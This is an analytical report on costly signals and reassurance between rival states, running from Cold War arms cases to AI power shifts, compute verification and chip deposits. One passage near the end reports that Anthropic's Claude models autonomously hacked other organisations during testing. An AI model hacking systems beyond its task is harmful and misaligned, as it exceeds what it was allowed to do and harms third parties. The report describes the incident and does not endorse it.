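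These explanations were partly true. Khrushchev wanted to save money and weaken NATO's unity, and was shifting towards missiles. In 1960 the Swedish colonel Nils Lund judged that Soviet progress in nuclear weapons and rockets had made the cuts fairly safe. An expansionist government might also have made them, so a cautious observer had reason to raise his trust only a little. Suppose he put the chance that the Soviet Union was security-seeking at 20 per cent, and thought that a security-seeking government would make the cuts nine times in ten and an expansionist one seven times in ten. Seeing the cuts should raise his estimate to about 24 per cent.

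But in May 1955 American analysts had predicted that the size of Soviet forces would stay "substantially unchanged". If an expansionist Soviet Union had such good reasons to shrink its army, the analysts should have expected the cut. People who explain each surprise afterwards as normal behaviour for an enemy never have to revise their opinion of that enemy. Dulles was more consistent, since he had said in November 1955 that the burden of defence might force the Soviets to cut even without an agreement.

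In a 1962 article, *The Belief System and National Images*, the political scientist Ole Holsti examined Dulles's public statements and found that when Dulles saw the Soviets becoming less hostile, he attributed it to weakness or failure and hardly changed his general opinion of them. Asked about the 1956 cut in the Soviet army, Dulles told reporters that he would rather have the men standing guard than making atomic bombs, which implied that a smaller army was also a threat.

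In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), Jervis argues that everyone fits new evidence to existing beliefs, and that this is often sensible because single events are ambiguous. The danger is that a government will stop asking what evidence could change its mind. Eisenhower did have such evidence in mind. In July 1955 he had proposed "Open Skies", under which each country could photograph the other from the air, but the Soviets had refused. His request was reasonable because the Soviet government was hiding the size of its army.

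In a December 1959 memo to the party leadership, Khrushchev (1959) proposed the largest of his troop cuts and said the Soviet Union should make it even if nobody reciprocated. He thought missiles now protected the country and that a huge army only held back the economy. He also expected the cut to be "an irresistible blow at the enemies of peace" (Wilson Center Digital Archive translation).

This time American intelligence largely accepted his figures. CIA director Allen Dulles, the secretary's brother, told Eisenhower's advisers that Khrushchev was a "missile enthusiast" who seemed to have ruled out starting a general war. Even so, Bowen finds little discussion of an American cut in return. A presidential adviser had just recommended keeping at least 2.5 million American troops for small wars, although the plan would bring Soviet forces down to 2.42 million. The discussion soon returned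 to Soviet missiles, which the cut did not limit.

Khrushchev also undermined his own message. Soviet troops had crushed the Hungarian uprising in 1956, and in 1958 he had demanded that Western forces leave Berlin. In July 1961 he suspended the reductions, blaming a Western build-up over Berlin, as the blog Real Time 1960s recounts.

### Missiles already on order

In 1967 the United States stopped at 1,054 land-based intercontinental missiles. The Soviet Union had fewer than 300 in 1965, passed the American total by about 1970, and had some 1,600 when the two countries signed the SALT I agreement in 1972. A former official interviewed in the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Engineer Memoirs* says the Soviets also went up to 62 missile submarines while the Americans stayed at about 40. However, 62 was the SALT I ceiling, which the Soviets reached only later in the decade.

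The American halt was a poor signal. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, thought that more missiles would add little to the damage the United States could already do, so stopping saved money. He did not present the halt as an invitation to reciprocate. American nuclear forces also kept growing. From 1970 the United States put several warheads on each of many missiles, and its total of long-range warheads roughly doubled in five years, so a Soviet planner who counted warheads would have seen no restraint.

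The Soviet build-up had also begun before the United States halted its own. Soviet leaders ordered the main missiles in the early 1960s, when they were far behind the United States and had just backed down over Cuba. Those orders committed factories and construction crews for years. When weapons take a decade to design and build, following Osgood's advice to persist could mean waiting longer than most Western leaders stay in office.

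Momentum doesn't fully explain the Soviet buildup, because a government that wanted only equality could have stopped near 1,000 missiles, and the Soviet Union built about 600 more. In 1969 the American defence secretary, Melvin Laird, told Congress that the Soviets were seeking the ability to destroy American forces in a first strike. His main evidence was a very large missile, the SS-9. James Schlesinger, who later held the same office, says in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with James Schlesinger, 1987* that Laird perhaps overstated the danger, because the SS-9 did not carry several separately aimed warheads. The number of missiles fits Laird's view, but it also fits the possibility that the Soviets wanted extra missiles to make up for having fewer bombers and warheads.

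American programmes had momentum too. In papers for the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the military, Schlesinger criticised analysts for ignoring how history and bureaucracy affected arms decisions. The National Institute for Public Policy (2024) describes his view that an "underlying Pearl Harbor complex", or fear of another surprise attack, had driven the United States to build bombers and missiles to close gaps that didn't exist. Memories of the German invasion of 1941 could have shaped Soviet forces just as much.

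### Carter's bomber and neutron weapon

On 30 June 1977, President Carter cancelled production of the B-1 bomber. He could do its job more cheaply by arming existing B-52 bombers with cruise missiles able to fly under Soviet radar. His administration was also secretly developing stealth aircraft. The decision therefore gave the Soviets little reason to feel safer or to reciprocate.

Carter's wider policy showed little restraint either. His defence secretary, Harold Brown, supported a new land-based missile and sped up work on a larger missile submarine. Brown also defended a 1980 directive on nuclear targeting that liberal supporters of arms control found "warlike and dangerous", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Secretary of Defense Harold Brown* (2017).

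The neutron weapon is a better test because Carter asked for something in return. It was a small nuclear warhead that killed mainly by radiation, and NATO wanted it to use against Soviet tank crews. In April 1978 Carter put off production and said his final decision would depend on whether the Soviets showed restraint in their own weapons and deployments. The delay angered the West German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, who had taken political risks to support the weapon.

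Later that month the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, offered not to build neutron weapons if the United States didn't. Carter said the offer meant nothing, because the Soviets had no use for a weapon designed to stop massed Soviet tanks. His objection was reasonable, but Soviet officials could have said much the same about the B-1. The Soviet Union kept deploying the SS-20, a new missile aimed at Western Europe. In 1981 President Reagan ordered production of both the neutron weapon and a new version of the B-1.

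### The secret biological programme

President Nixon renounced biological weapons on 25 November 1969 and ordered American stocks destroyed. His advisers saw little military use for weapons that acted slowly and could spread unpredictably, and the United States still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. It also had an interest in discouraging poorer countries from acquiring a cheap means of mass killing. In 1972 the United States, the Soviet Union and many other countries signed a convention that banned biological weapons but did not provide for routine inspections.

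Within two years of signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes that worked on biological weapons. The programme grew to employ tens of thousands of people. In April 1979, anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

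This is the clearest case here of a state exploiting restraint, because the Soviet government promised to stop and then expanded its programme. But fear may have contributed. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy director, later wrote that he had believed the Americans were hiding a programme of their own until he toured their old sites in December 1991. The former diplomat Raymond Garthoff has reported that American intelligence encouraged that belief by feeding Moscow false information about a continuing programme through double agents. If he is right, the United States was undermining one of its most convincing acts of restraint.

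Fear doesn't excuse Soviet leaders for signing the convention and then secretly violating it. They could have asked for inspections if they doubted the Americans. The deception did not leave the United States helpless, because it had not relied on biological weapons for deterrence. That made Nixon's step safe even if the Soviets cheated, but it also made the step only weak evidence of American goodwill.

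### Gorbachev's halt to nuclear tests

Gorbachev's test moratorium came closest to Osgood's instructions. He announced it in advance and invited the United States to join. It began on 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, and was supposed to last five months, but he extended it several times while the United States carried out more than twenty tests. The Soviets resumed testing in February 1987, after the first American test of that year.

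According to NZPA-Reuter's *Reagan not ready yet*, President Reagan refused to join the Soviet halt to nuclear testing because the United States was behind in perfecting some advanced weapons. He offered instead to let a Soviet team watch a test in Nevada. His administration still refused the following March, when Gorbachev promised not to test for as long as the Americans didn't. In the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Won’t Test A-Arms if U.S. Doesn’t*, a White House spokesman explained that nuclear weapons would remain an important part of the American deterrent.

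American officials also suspected a publicity campaign. In August 1986, analysts at FBIS, the US government service that monitored foreign broadcasts, judged that Gorbachev had aimed his latest extension mainly at Reagan's critics in Western Europe and the United States (FBIS 1986). They were probably right, but this does not show that the offer was insincere, because Gorbachev could hardly put pressure on Reagan without appealing to his critics.

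But even a president who fully trusted Gorbachev might have refused to stop nuclear testing. The Reagan administration wanted to check old warheads and develop new ones, whatever the Soviets did. Contrary to Osgood's advice, Gorbachev asked for one particular response, which the United States was especially unwilling to give, and nothing else would have satisfied him.

The Soviet halt to nuclear testing also required less sacrifice at first than it did later. A country that has just finished a series of tests can easily pause for five months, and American officials said the Soviets had done that. An eighteen-month pause while the United States kept testing was harder to dismiss. The Soviet government had also long resisted foreign monitoring, but in July 1986 it let American scientists set up earthquake detectors near its main test site, which made cheating more difficult.

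### The hawks' lesson

Many American conservatives concluded from the 1970s that restraint only helped the Soviets. They often cited a remark by Harold Brown, which the official in the *Engineer Memoirs* remembered as "When we built, they built. When we cut, they built even more." Brown was Carter's defence secretary, so the remark was hard to dismiss as propaganda. The Heritage Foundation calculated that the Soviet Union spent almost $400 billion more than the United States on new weapons between 1970 and 1980, while American defence spending fell in real terms in seven of the ten years.

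The historian Richard Pipes, who advised Reagan on the Soviet Union, said in a 1986 interview in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting that the country was striving for "global hegemony" by military, political and economic means. If he was right, there was no point in waiting for it to reciprocate restraint. The best evidence for his view is the Soviet biological weapons programme and the 1979 invasion of Afghanistan.

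Brown himself was less certain. According to the conservative campaigner Phyllis Schlafly, he said he didn't know why the Soviets were pushing so hard to improve their nuclear forces. In January 1980 he told Congress that the Soviet military effort had been about 50 per cent larger than the American one in 1979. The Christian Science Monitor's *Brown tells Congress why US needs new arms, and SALT* reports that he still supported SALT II, a treaty that would have capped both countries' missiles and bombers. He favoured limits that bound both sides and that American intelligence could check.

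Brown's remark also counts against part of the hawks' own programme. If the Soviets would build no matter what the United States did, then building more would not have made them stop either. Yet the official who quoted Brown said the Reagan administration expected its build-up to give it leverage in negotiations, which could work only if Soviet decisions depended partly on American ones.

Estimates of Soviet spending were uncertain as well. Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's defence secretary, told Congress that Soviet defence spending had grown by 5 per cent a year for a decade. According to a press report in the Reagan Library, CIA analysts were by then estimating that growth had been much slower since the late 1970s, and some thought it might have stopped. The Soviet arsenal would still have been very large, but the lower estimates weaken the claim that Soviet leaders always took advantage of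 American restraint by building faster.

A stronger defence of restraint is that most of the American steps were never designed as signals. McNamara was avoiding waste, Carter had found a cheaper weapon, and American spending fell in the early 1970s largely because the Vietnam War was ending. Hawks can answer that a peaceful rival would have welcomed the chance to spend less, even without being invited to. But a government can't be expected to reciprocate a step that it has no reason to see as a signal.

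Khrushchev and Gorbachev made the two longest public efforts at restraint among these cases, and the United States failed to respond to either. A Soviet hawk in the 1960s could have made Brown's complaint, because Khrushchev announced his largest troop cut in January 1960, and over the next seven years the United States went from about a dozen intercontinental missiles to more than a thousand. Both the American build-up and the later Soviet one had causes of their own, which in the American case included Khrushchev's boasts about Soviet missiles.

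### How the choice of cases affects the tally

None of this gives a reliable rate at which rivals answer restraint, because people tend to remember gestures that led to a treaty and forget those that led nowhere. Suppose rivals answer 30 of 100 unilateral steps, and historians write about 80 per cent of the answered steps but only 20 per cent of the rest. Readers will then find about 24 successes and 14 failures, and may conclude that rivals answer restraint 63 per cent of the time instead of 30. Hawks who collect the failures can make the rate look too low.

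A longer list of cases doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In an appendix, Bowen lists 29 Soviet attempts at reassurance between 1953 and 1989 and counts ten as failures. Many of the 19 successes are treaties or summits, in which both governments acted together. The successes also include Khrushchev's removal from power, and the failures include two Soviet walkouts from arms talks, none of which was an act of restraint. The list omits the test halt of 1985–87, and it includes no American steps because Bowen studied only Soviet signals.

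Four of the five unilateral troop cuts failed, though that count depends on the definition of success. The appendix lists the 1960 cut as a failure, but Bowen concludes in the chapter on it that American officials assessed the signal correctly. Counting the cut as a success on that basis raises the number of successes from one to two. It would still be a failure if success required the United States to promptly make a cut of its own.

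Whether an initiative looks unanswered also depends on when you count. In January 1986 Gorbachev proposed abolishing all nuclear weapons by 2000. Many American officials called the proposal propaganda, and Gorbachev believed that Washington had dismissed it, so anyone counting unanswered Soviet initiatives that summer would have included it. However, the National Security Archive's *Soviet nuclear abolition proposal in January 1986 welcomed by Reagan* (2016) shows that the president welcomed it in private, and that it helped lead to the Reykjavik summit that October and the INF Treaty a year later.

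## Why is reassurance harder when AI may shift power?

Some Western analysts doubted Gorbachev because the Soviet Union might return to its old aims once it had recovered its strength. AI raises the same doubt about a state that could become stronger than any before it. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would leave them alone even with a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on every rival and keep that position. Rivals would have to believe both that the United States is peaceful now and that it would stay peaceful once nobody could stop it.

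Patell and Guest don't claim that AI will make such an advantage possible. To gain it, a country would have to reduce the expected harm from nuclear retaliation to a level it could accept, which would take several demanding technical advances. But a rival may fear the advantage anyway, and a government that expects to lose its independence may attack while it still can. Patell and Guest defend restraint as a way to protect the United States from that war, which would do the country great harm even if it won.

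A rival can fear that AI will shift power toward the United States even when the American government didn't build it. After Google DeepMind's AlphaGo surpassed human players at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. A rival may therefore want reassurance about systems that the government neither owns nor controls.

### Promises that a stronger state could break

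In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) explains how a large, rapid shift in power can cause a war between governments that understand each other perfectly. Suppose two states will divide something worth 100 next year. If they fight for it now, each has an even chance of winning, but the fighting destroys a fifth of the value, so each can expect 40. Both would prefer an even split next year, which gives them 50 each. But if one state will be overwhelmingly strong by then, it will have no reason to honour the split. The other would get nothing by waiting, so it does better to fight now for an expected 40.

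Better information would not prevent this war, because neither side is mistaken about the other. Powell similarly argues that in 1939 Britain became more willing to fight as it grew more certain of what Hitler wanted.

Patell and Guest call their version of this the power-shift problem. A signal has to influence what a state will do after it has become far more powerful, and most costs that matter today may not matter then. If AI made the American economy many times larger, a sum that is painful to lose now could become trivial.

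Good behaviour before the shift is also weak evidence of how a state will behave afterwards. Yoder points out that a rising state may cooperate only because others can still punish it, a pressure that will ease as it gains power. A rising state's threats to fight, by contrast, become more believable, because it will be more willing to fight when it is stronger.

The type-shift problem is that a state's aims may change before the advantage arrives. Kydd's model and most others treat a state's type as fixed, but elections replace leaders, and leaders change their minds. So much power might also make a government more aggressive. No official has ever held a decisive strategic advantage, so a rival has no past behavior to judge by.

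### Four kinds of cost

In a 1997 article, *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, the political scientist James Fearon argued that a state can make a signal costly in two ways, by sinking costs or by tying its hands. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, noticed that these differ in when the state incurs the cost and whether its later conduct affects how large it is. The other combinations of these two features allow two more kinds of costly signal.

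| | The state pays whatever it does later | The cost depends on what it does later |
|---|---|---|
| It pays now | Sunk cost | Reducible cost |
| It pays later | Installment cost | Tying hands |

A sunk cost is one that a state pays immediately and cannot recover. Burning money is the pure case. Sending troops to a border is the usual example, but it isn't purely a sunk cost because it also improves the state's chances in a war.

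A state ties its hands by making a commitment and arranging to face consequences only if it breaks it. For example, a president might publicly promise to respect other countries' sovereignty, so that voters and allies would punish a breach.

A state pays an installment cost later, whatever it does, as with the upkeep of a nuclear base abroad. Quek estimates that maintaining a NATO base with 20 warheads costs about $260 million a year. If the state can close the base and stop paying, its rival also has to judge whether it will keep paying.

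A reducible cost is one that a state incurs now but can partly or wholly recover through its later actions. Quek's example is a government that builds bomb shelters to show it is ready to fight. If war comes, the shelters reduce the damage, which recovers some of their cost. Patell and Guest reverse the idea to make it work for reassurance. A state could hand something valuable to a third party and get it back only if it left its rivals alone.

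Quek tested all four kinds of cost in experiments with 1,707 American adults in December 2017. Each made a signal more credible when the cost was high, but only reducible costs did when it was low. However, Quek developed the theory mainly for threats, and a state that wants to look peaceful has to overcome different suspicions from one that wants to look determined.

### Why paying in advance fails

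Patell and Guest model the four kinds of cost in a simple game. First, the United States chooses a signal. Its rival sees the signal and either attacks or waits. If the rival waits, the United States gains a decisive advantage and chooses whether to use it to dominate the rival. The rival doesn't know whether the United States is security-seeking or expansionist, types that Patell and Guest call "restrained" and "aggressive".

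Whether the rival attacks depends heavily on the size of the payoffs. In this example, war gives each side a payoff of −10. Domination by the United States gives the rival −100 and an expansionist United States 100, while a security-seeking United States gains nothing from it. If the United States gets the advantage and doesn't use it, both sides get 0. The rival will then attack if it thinks the chance of domination is above 10 per cent, because its expected payoff from waiting would be lower than −10.

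Suppose the United States tries to prevent the attack by paying a sunk cost. A security-seeking government would pay up to 10, which is what it would lose in a war. An expansionist government would pay up to 110, because it would avoid the war and keep its chance to gain 100. The expansionist would therefore pay any price the security-seeking government would. A price above 110 would deter the expansionist, but a security-seeking government would rather fight than pay it.

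So no sunk cost can separate the two types in this game. Patell and Guest show that this remains true even if an expansionist strongly dislikes leaving its advantage unused. Installment costs fail for the same reason, since the United States would pay them whether or not it dominated its rival. A very large expense might even backfire. If the United States spent 50 to avoid a war that would cost it 10, a rival could reasonably suspect that it had more to gain from the delay.

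### Why Kydd found a signal that works

Kydd's finding that a suitable first step always exists comes from a game with different payoffs, so it may not contradict this result. In his game, an expansionist gives up an immediate gain by holding back, and being trusted later is worth the same to both types.

In Patell and Guest's game, an expansionist state has nothing to exploit until the decisive advantage arrives. It loses no more by waiting than a security-seeking state does, and it gains much more from being trusted.

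Such a large final prize would make reassurance difficult even in Kydd's game. With trust at 25 per cent, the first step had to be worth at least half as much as everything that followed. If what follows is a decisive strategic advantage, the state would have to pass up a gain today worth at least half as much as the power to dominate every rival, and no state has a gain that large to pass up.

Patell and Guest also assume that a sunk cost hurts both types equally, which wasn't true of Gorbachev's tank withdrawals. But with the numbers above, a step would have to hurt an expansionist by more than 110 and a security-seeking state by less than 10. It is hard to see what could do that except giving up the means of domination, which they treat separately as a "foreclosure guarantee".

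Yoder and Haynes cite several other models of shifting power in which reassurance remains possible in theory as one side rises. In *A Question of Costliness*, Haynes (2019) finds that signalling is harder when a state is unsure of both its rival's aims and how far ahead its rival is looking. Passing up a small gain would be good evidence of peaceful intent if all expansionists were impatient, but a patient one would also pass it up and wait for something larger. AI may give patient expansionists an unusually strong reason to wait.

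### Penalties large enough to matter

Tying hands can prevent the war in Patell and Guest's game if the penalty for domination is at least as large as the gain from it (100 in this example). Even an expansionist United States would then leave its rival alone. The rival wouldn't need to know which type it faced, and it wouldn't find out, because both types would accept and keep the commitment. The commitment works by changing what the United States would do, much as Egypt's acceptance of Israel did in the game of binding commitments described earlier.

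A tied-hands signal can reveal a state's type only if an expansionist would rather fight early than hold an advantage it cannot use, perhaps because it expects the rival to catch up. In this example, the expansionist would have to lose at least 10 by leaving the advantage unused, and the penalty would have to be at least 110. It would then reveal its type by refusing the commitment, and the rival would attack, so the signal would not prevent war.

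It is hard to see who could impose a penalty of 100 on a state that dominates the world. American voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the country gains from it. Other governments usually punish a broken promise by refusing to cooperate later, but a state with a decisive advantage may not need their cooperation. A 2025 survey experiment by Takei, which Patell and Guest cite, suggests that the prospect of such punishment can make assurances credible, but its participants didn't face a prize of this size.

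Patell and Guest think the United States would still face some penalty for choosing to rule by force, because it would lose a future in which it used powerful AI to grow richer and stay admired. They doubt that this loss alone would be enough to reassure a rival.

A reducible cost doesn't depend on voters or allies to punish anyone, because the state has already handed over the deposit. But the deposit would also have to be worth at least 100, and keep that value after AI has transformed the economy. It creates a new danger too, because in the model the United States loses the deposit if the rival attacks anyway, which raises its loss from a war from 10 to 110.

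### When leaders or aims may change

Suppose a signal has convinced the rival that the United States is security-seeking today. If *p* is the chance that it will turn expansionist before it gains the advantage, *c* is the cost of war to the rival and *V* is the rival's loss from domination, waiting costs the rival *pV* on average. It will wait only if

*p* ≤ *c*/*V*.

If war means a loss of 10 and domination a loss of 100, the limit is 10 per cent. That is far below the 40 per cent chance of a hardline takeover in the earlier Gorbachev example, because here the loss from misplaced trust is so much larger than the loss from acting early.

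The two doubts also combine. If the rival is 95 per cent sure that the United States is security-seeking now, and sees a 10 per cent chance that such a government would turn expansionist, the total chance that it faces an expansionist United States, now or later, is 14.5 per cent. The rival should attack, even though neither doubt alone would justify it.

Patell and Guest present this as a way the tying-hands arrangement could fail, but that doesn't follow if the penalty is large enough. A penalty that restrains an expansionist government now will also restrain one that becomes expansionist later. The 10 per cent limit applies to signals that work by showing what a state wants, and to penalties that a future government might choose to accept. A rival that worries about the next president should therefore care more about arrangements that would bind both presidents than about the current one's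 character.

The limit also depends heavily on what the rival would do instead of waiting. If attacking the United States risked a nuclear war that would mean a loss of 60 for the rival, it would tolerate a 60 per cent chance of domination. If it could stop the American project by sabotage with a loss of only 2, it would tolerate only a 2 per cent chance. If the sabotage worked only half the time, it would tolerate 4 per cent. Reassurance is therefore much harder when a rival can stop the project reliably and with little loss to itself.

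### The case that rivals cannot trust each other

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) think rivals can find and disrupt each other's AI projects. Advanced AI needs data centres too large and hot to hide easily underground, security at most AI companies is lax, and the supply chains for the best chips are fragile. They defend a policy of deterrence in which states threaten to sabotage any project that could produce superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* lists cyberattacks on data centres and physical strikes on computing and energy infrastructure as possible methods.

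Their argument starts from the claim that "States cannot trust that rivals won't use ASI against them", where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence. They write that American assurances of peaceful use would not reassure Russia. They also expect the lead to last. Although the United States and China may be only months apart in AI, a country whose AI systems could do AI research without human help might improve them too quickly for anyone to catch up.

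The Russian example is convincing about purely verbal assurances, but it doesn't show that Russia would ignore a commitment backed by a large penalty, or one that removed the means of attack. Patell and Guest criticise Hendrycks and Khoja for not considering whether a state could build trust by demonstrating restraint. But Patell and Guest's own model gives pessimists considerable support, since two of the four kinds of cost fail completely and the other two need enormous stakes.

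### Why partial reassurance may be enough

Patell and Guest's main reply is that the model assumes too much certainty. A real rival might doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is on course to get one, or that it would use one for domination. Each doubt makes waiting less dangerous. The table uses the same costs of 10 and 100 to show how much trust a rival would need before it chose to wait.

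| Chance that a decisive advantage is possible | Chance that the United States gets it, if possible | Trust the rival needs |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 90% |
| 90% | 90% | 88% |
| 50% | 50% | 60% |
| 30% | 30% | None |

In the last row, the rival would wait even if it were sure that the United States was expansionist, because the chance of domination would be only 9 per cent. In the third row, a signal that raised trust from 55 to 65 per cent could prevent a war, but the same signal would be useless in the first row. A measure can therefore be worth taking even if it would never satisfy a rival that was certain of the American lead.

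An advantage might also be temporary. If the rival expects to catch up within ten years, an American commitment only has to hold for that long. CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy* gives this view some support by predicting several centres of power in the coming decades, but this would reassure a rival only if the rival shared the prediction. The paper uses "restraint" in a different sense, to mean a foreign policy with fewer military commitments.

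Uncertainty is a fragile basis for peace, though. If AI progress convinced the rival that the first two chances were each 90 per cent instead of 50, it would need 88 per cent trust instead of 60. A commitment that had kept the peace for years could then become inadequate within months, just as the advantage began to look likely. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put months or years between fully automated AI research and superintelligence. A rival that expects that much warning has less reason to attack early on a small suspicion, but only if it is confident that it would notice the change and could still act.

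The two approaches are partly compatible. Hendrycks and Khoja also want rivals to discuss which activities would provoke sabotage and to inspect each other's data centres. Inspections could help a state show it was keeping a commitment. Patell and Guest say only that restraint is worth comparing with the alternatives.

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) disputes the assumption that winning the race would be worth so much. If building superintelligence could start a war, produce a system that nobody controls or undermine the builder's political institutions, the United States and China might both prefer that neither build it. The race would then be a stag hunt, like the game between two security-seeking states. Each country would have to believe that the other feared those dangers, which may be easier than believing in its goodwill. But a stag hunt has a stable outcome in which both sides race. A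 government confident that it could control the system might also still want to build it first.

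## Which AI steps could reassure a rival, and what would they cost?

A government can reassure a rival by taking a step that an expansionist government would refuse, or by giving up some of its own means of attack. Either way, the rival must be able to see the step, and the government loses money, capability or secrecy by taking it. Researchers have proposed AI steps ranging from switching off a data centre to rewriting the law on war, and most do well on some of these tests but badly on others.

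In its 2023 report *Decoding Intentions*, CSET, a technology research centre at Georgetown University, sorted possible AI signals by Quek's four kinds of cost. A public promise to test AI models ties a government's hands. Licensing rules and test facilities are sunk costs, accounting for the chips in data centres is an installment cost, and investing in models whose workings people can interpret is a reducible cost. CSET aimed to prevent misunderstandings and accidental escalation, and modest signals may be enough for that. They are much less useful against the fear of a decisive strategic advantage, since sunk and installment costs both fail in Patell and Guest's model.

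A government may contradict its own signal. According to CNAS's *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2018), China told a United Nations meeting on 13 April 2018 that it wanted to ban the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, and the same day its air force published details of a contest for autonomous drone swarms. The proposed ban covered only use, so China could have supported it and kept developing the weapons.

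More recently, the United States and China both refused to sign a joint declaration on military AI at a summit in Spain, according to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*. A security-seeking government that distrusted its rival might also have refused, so the refusals don't show that either country is expansionist.

### What a rival can check

According to Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a rival has to confirm both that the data centres it knows about are doing what their owners declare and that there are no others. The paper describes six largely independent ways to do this. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors such as power meters. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and spying.

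Governments could start interviewing staff and protecting whistleblowers soon, but the results would depend on how many people knew about a violation and how loyal they were. Technical methods need much more development before they can stop a determined cheat.

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) likewise judged that nobody could yet verify rules about what a data centre computes. They thought five years of serious effort could make such verification possible, even if countries learned to train large models across many small sites. One of their schemes would put monitoring hardware in data centres. A separate centre that both sides had inspected would then run the checks without exposing either side's secrets. Harack and colleagues were much less hopeful about verifying rules for AI in weapons, which move around and which armies keep secret.

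Without the other side's help, a rival can mainly see buildings and power supplies. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that satellites reliably find data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Smaller sites are easier to mistake for ordinary buildings.

The research group Epoch AI has located only 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. It searched only for large sites, and it traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them, so an intelligence agency could probably do better. But hundreds of thousands of chips, perhaps millions, have no known owner. New chips are easier to track because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all of the advanced ones.

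A state could spread the equipment of a one-gigawatt data centre across 100 sites of 10 megawatts each. The sites a rival needs to find may also shrink. If a dangerous project needs a gigawatt today and better methods halve that need every year, it will fit into a 10-megawatt building in under seven years.

Spying may help rivals check some of each other's promises where other evidence falls short. IAPS thinks the United States probably couldn't stop China from following technical work inside American AI projects. If so, tighter security at American laboratories would protect their secrets but make American promises harder for China to check.

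### Idling or capping large clusters

Suppose the United States switched off a one-gigawatt data centre for three months. The table gives a rough estimate of the loss.

| Item | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Chips in the centre | 1 million H100s or equivalent | 10,000 for every 10 megawatts, from Koopmanschap and Barten |
| Time idle | 2,190 hours | A quarter of a year |
| Value of one chip for an hour | $2 | Assumption |
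| Value of the lost use | $4.4 billion | 1 million × 2,190 × $2 |
| Electricity saved | $0.1 billion | Assumes full power at $60 per megawatt-hour |

The net loss is a little over $4 billion. Alternatively, if the centre cost $40 billion to build and equip and would last five years, three months of idleness would waste $2 billion. Both estimates depend on assumed prices, so they show only that the loss is probably in the billions.

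A rival would learn more from what the idled chips had been doing than from the cost of idling them. The cost alone would not reassure the rival, because an expansionist government could pay it too. Such a government could easily idle a data centre that ran chatbots for paying customers, but it would be more reluctant to stop training its most capable model, because the delay would reduce its lead.

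A complete shutdown is easier to verify than a cap because inspectors only have to confirm that the chips are off. To verify a cap, they may have to know what the chips are computing. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that an operator can cut the power to a whole site from a single point.

The rival would still have to worry that the work had moved elsewhere, or that researchers were using the time to find methods that need fewer chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 possible ways to verify limits on research, including ways to find secret projects. These checks would have to cover much more than the idle data centre.

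Companies have held back some AI work without any agreement between governments. Goldstein's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* recounts that the American company Anthropic withheld its Mythos Preview model from release in April 2026. Anthropic later paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models after discovering that its Claude models had hacked other organisations, according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic Says It Hit the Brakes on AI Testing Following Autonomous Hacks*.

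CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* points out that some signals are unintentional and that companies may judge costs differently from governments. Withholding a model could even alarm a rival. Anthropic still had Mythos Preview after withholding it, so a Chinese official might conclude that the United States now had a powerful system that China could not examine.

### Keeping chips in a third country

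Patell and Guest suggest using chips as a deposit that a state would lose if it attacked a rival. The United States would put many of its chips in a country over which it had little control and use them remotely. If the United States broke its commitment, the host could seize or destroy the chips.

An expansionist government that deposited money could behave well until it got the money back and then attack. The chips, however, could stay abroad indefinitely because they would still be useful there. They might also hold their value better than money if AI made the economy much larger, though the United States would have to replace them as newer ones came out. Patell and Guest also mention prized historical artefacts as a deposit that AI could not make more plentiful.

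An expansionist government would dislike this arrangement because it would leave some of the machines it needed where someone else could destroy them. A security-seeking government would worry mainly that the host would seize the machines without cause. If it kept $40 billion of equipment abroad and put the chance of such a seizure at 5 per cent a year, its expected loss would be $2 billion a year. The host might also copy the models running on the chips.

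The deposit would have to be very large. A one-gigawatt site holds about 5 per cent of the world's frontier chips, if one treats all chips as alike, so a country that kept most of its chips at home could tolerate losing one such site. An aggressive United States might also try to take the chips back by force. The host could prevent this by destroying them as soon as it saw an attack on the rival, and the United States would then have to strike the host and the rival at once.

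The rival could count the chips abroad if the host let it in, but it would still want to know how many remained in the United States. It would also have to trust the host to act. A country that depended on American protection might not dare to seize American chips, while one friendly to China might seize them too readily.

### Admitting inspectors and outside evaluators

Both expansionist and security-seeking governments have secrets to protect from inspectors, though an expansionist government has more to hide and so should be more reluctant to let them in. Inspectors who checked that a data centre was obeying the rules might also learn how to copy its best model or where the country's defences were weak, a problem Harack and colleagues call the transparency-security trade-off. If both types of government would refuse inspection for this reason, a rival can learn little from a refusal about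 what a government wants.

Inspection methods that protect secrets could change this. Suppose either type of government would gain 5 from being trusted and lose 6 in secrets by admitting inspectors. An expansionist would lose another 4 by having to abandon its plans. Both would refuse. If better methods cut the loss of secrets from 6 to 2, the security-seeking government would accept, since it would lose 2 to gain 5, but the expansionist would still refuse because it would lose 6 in total.

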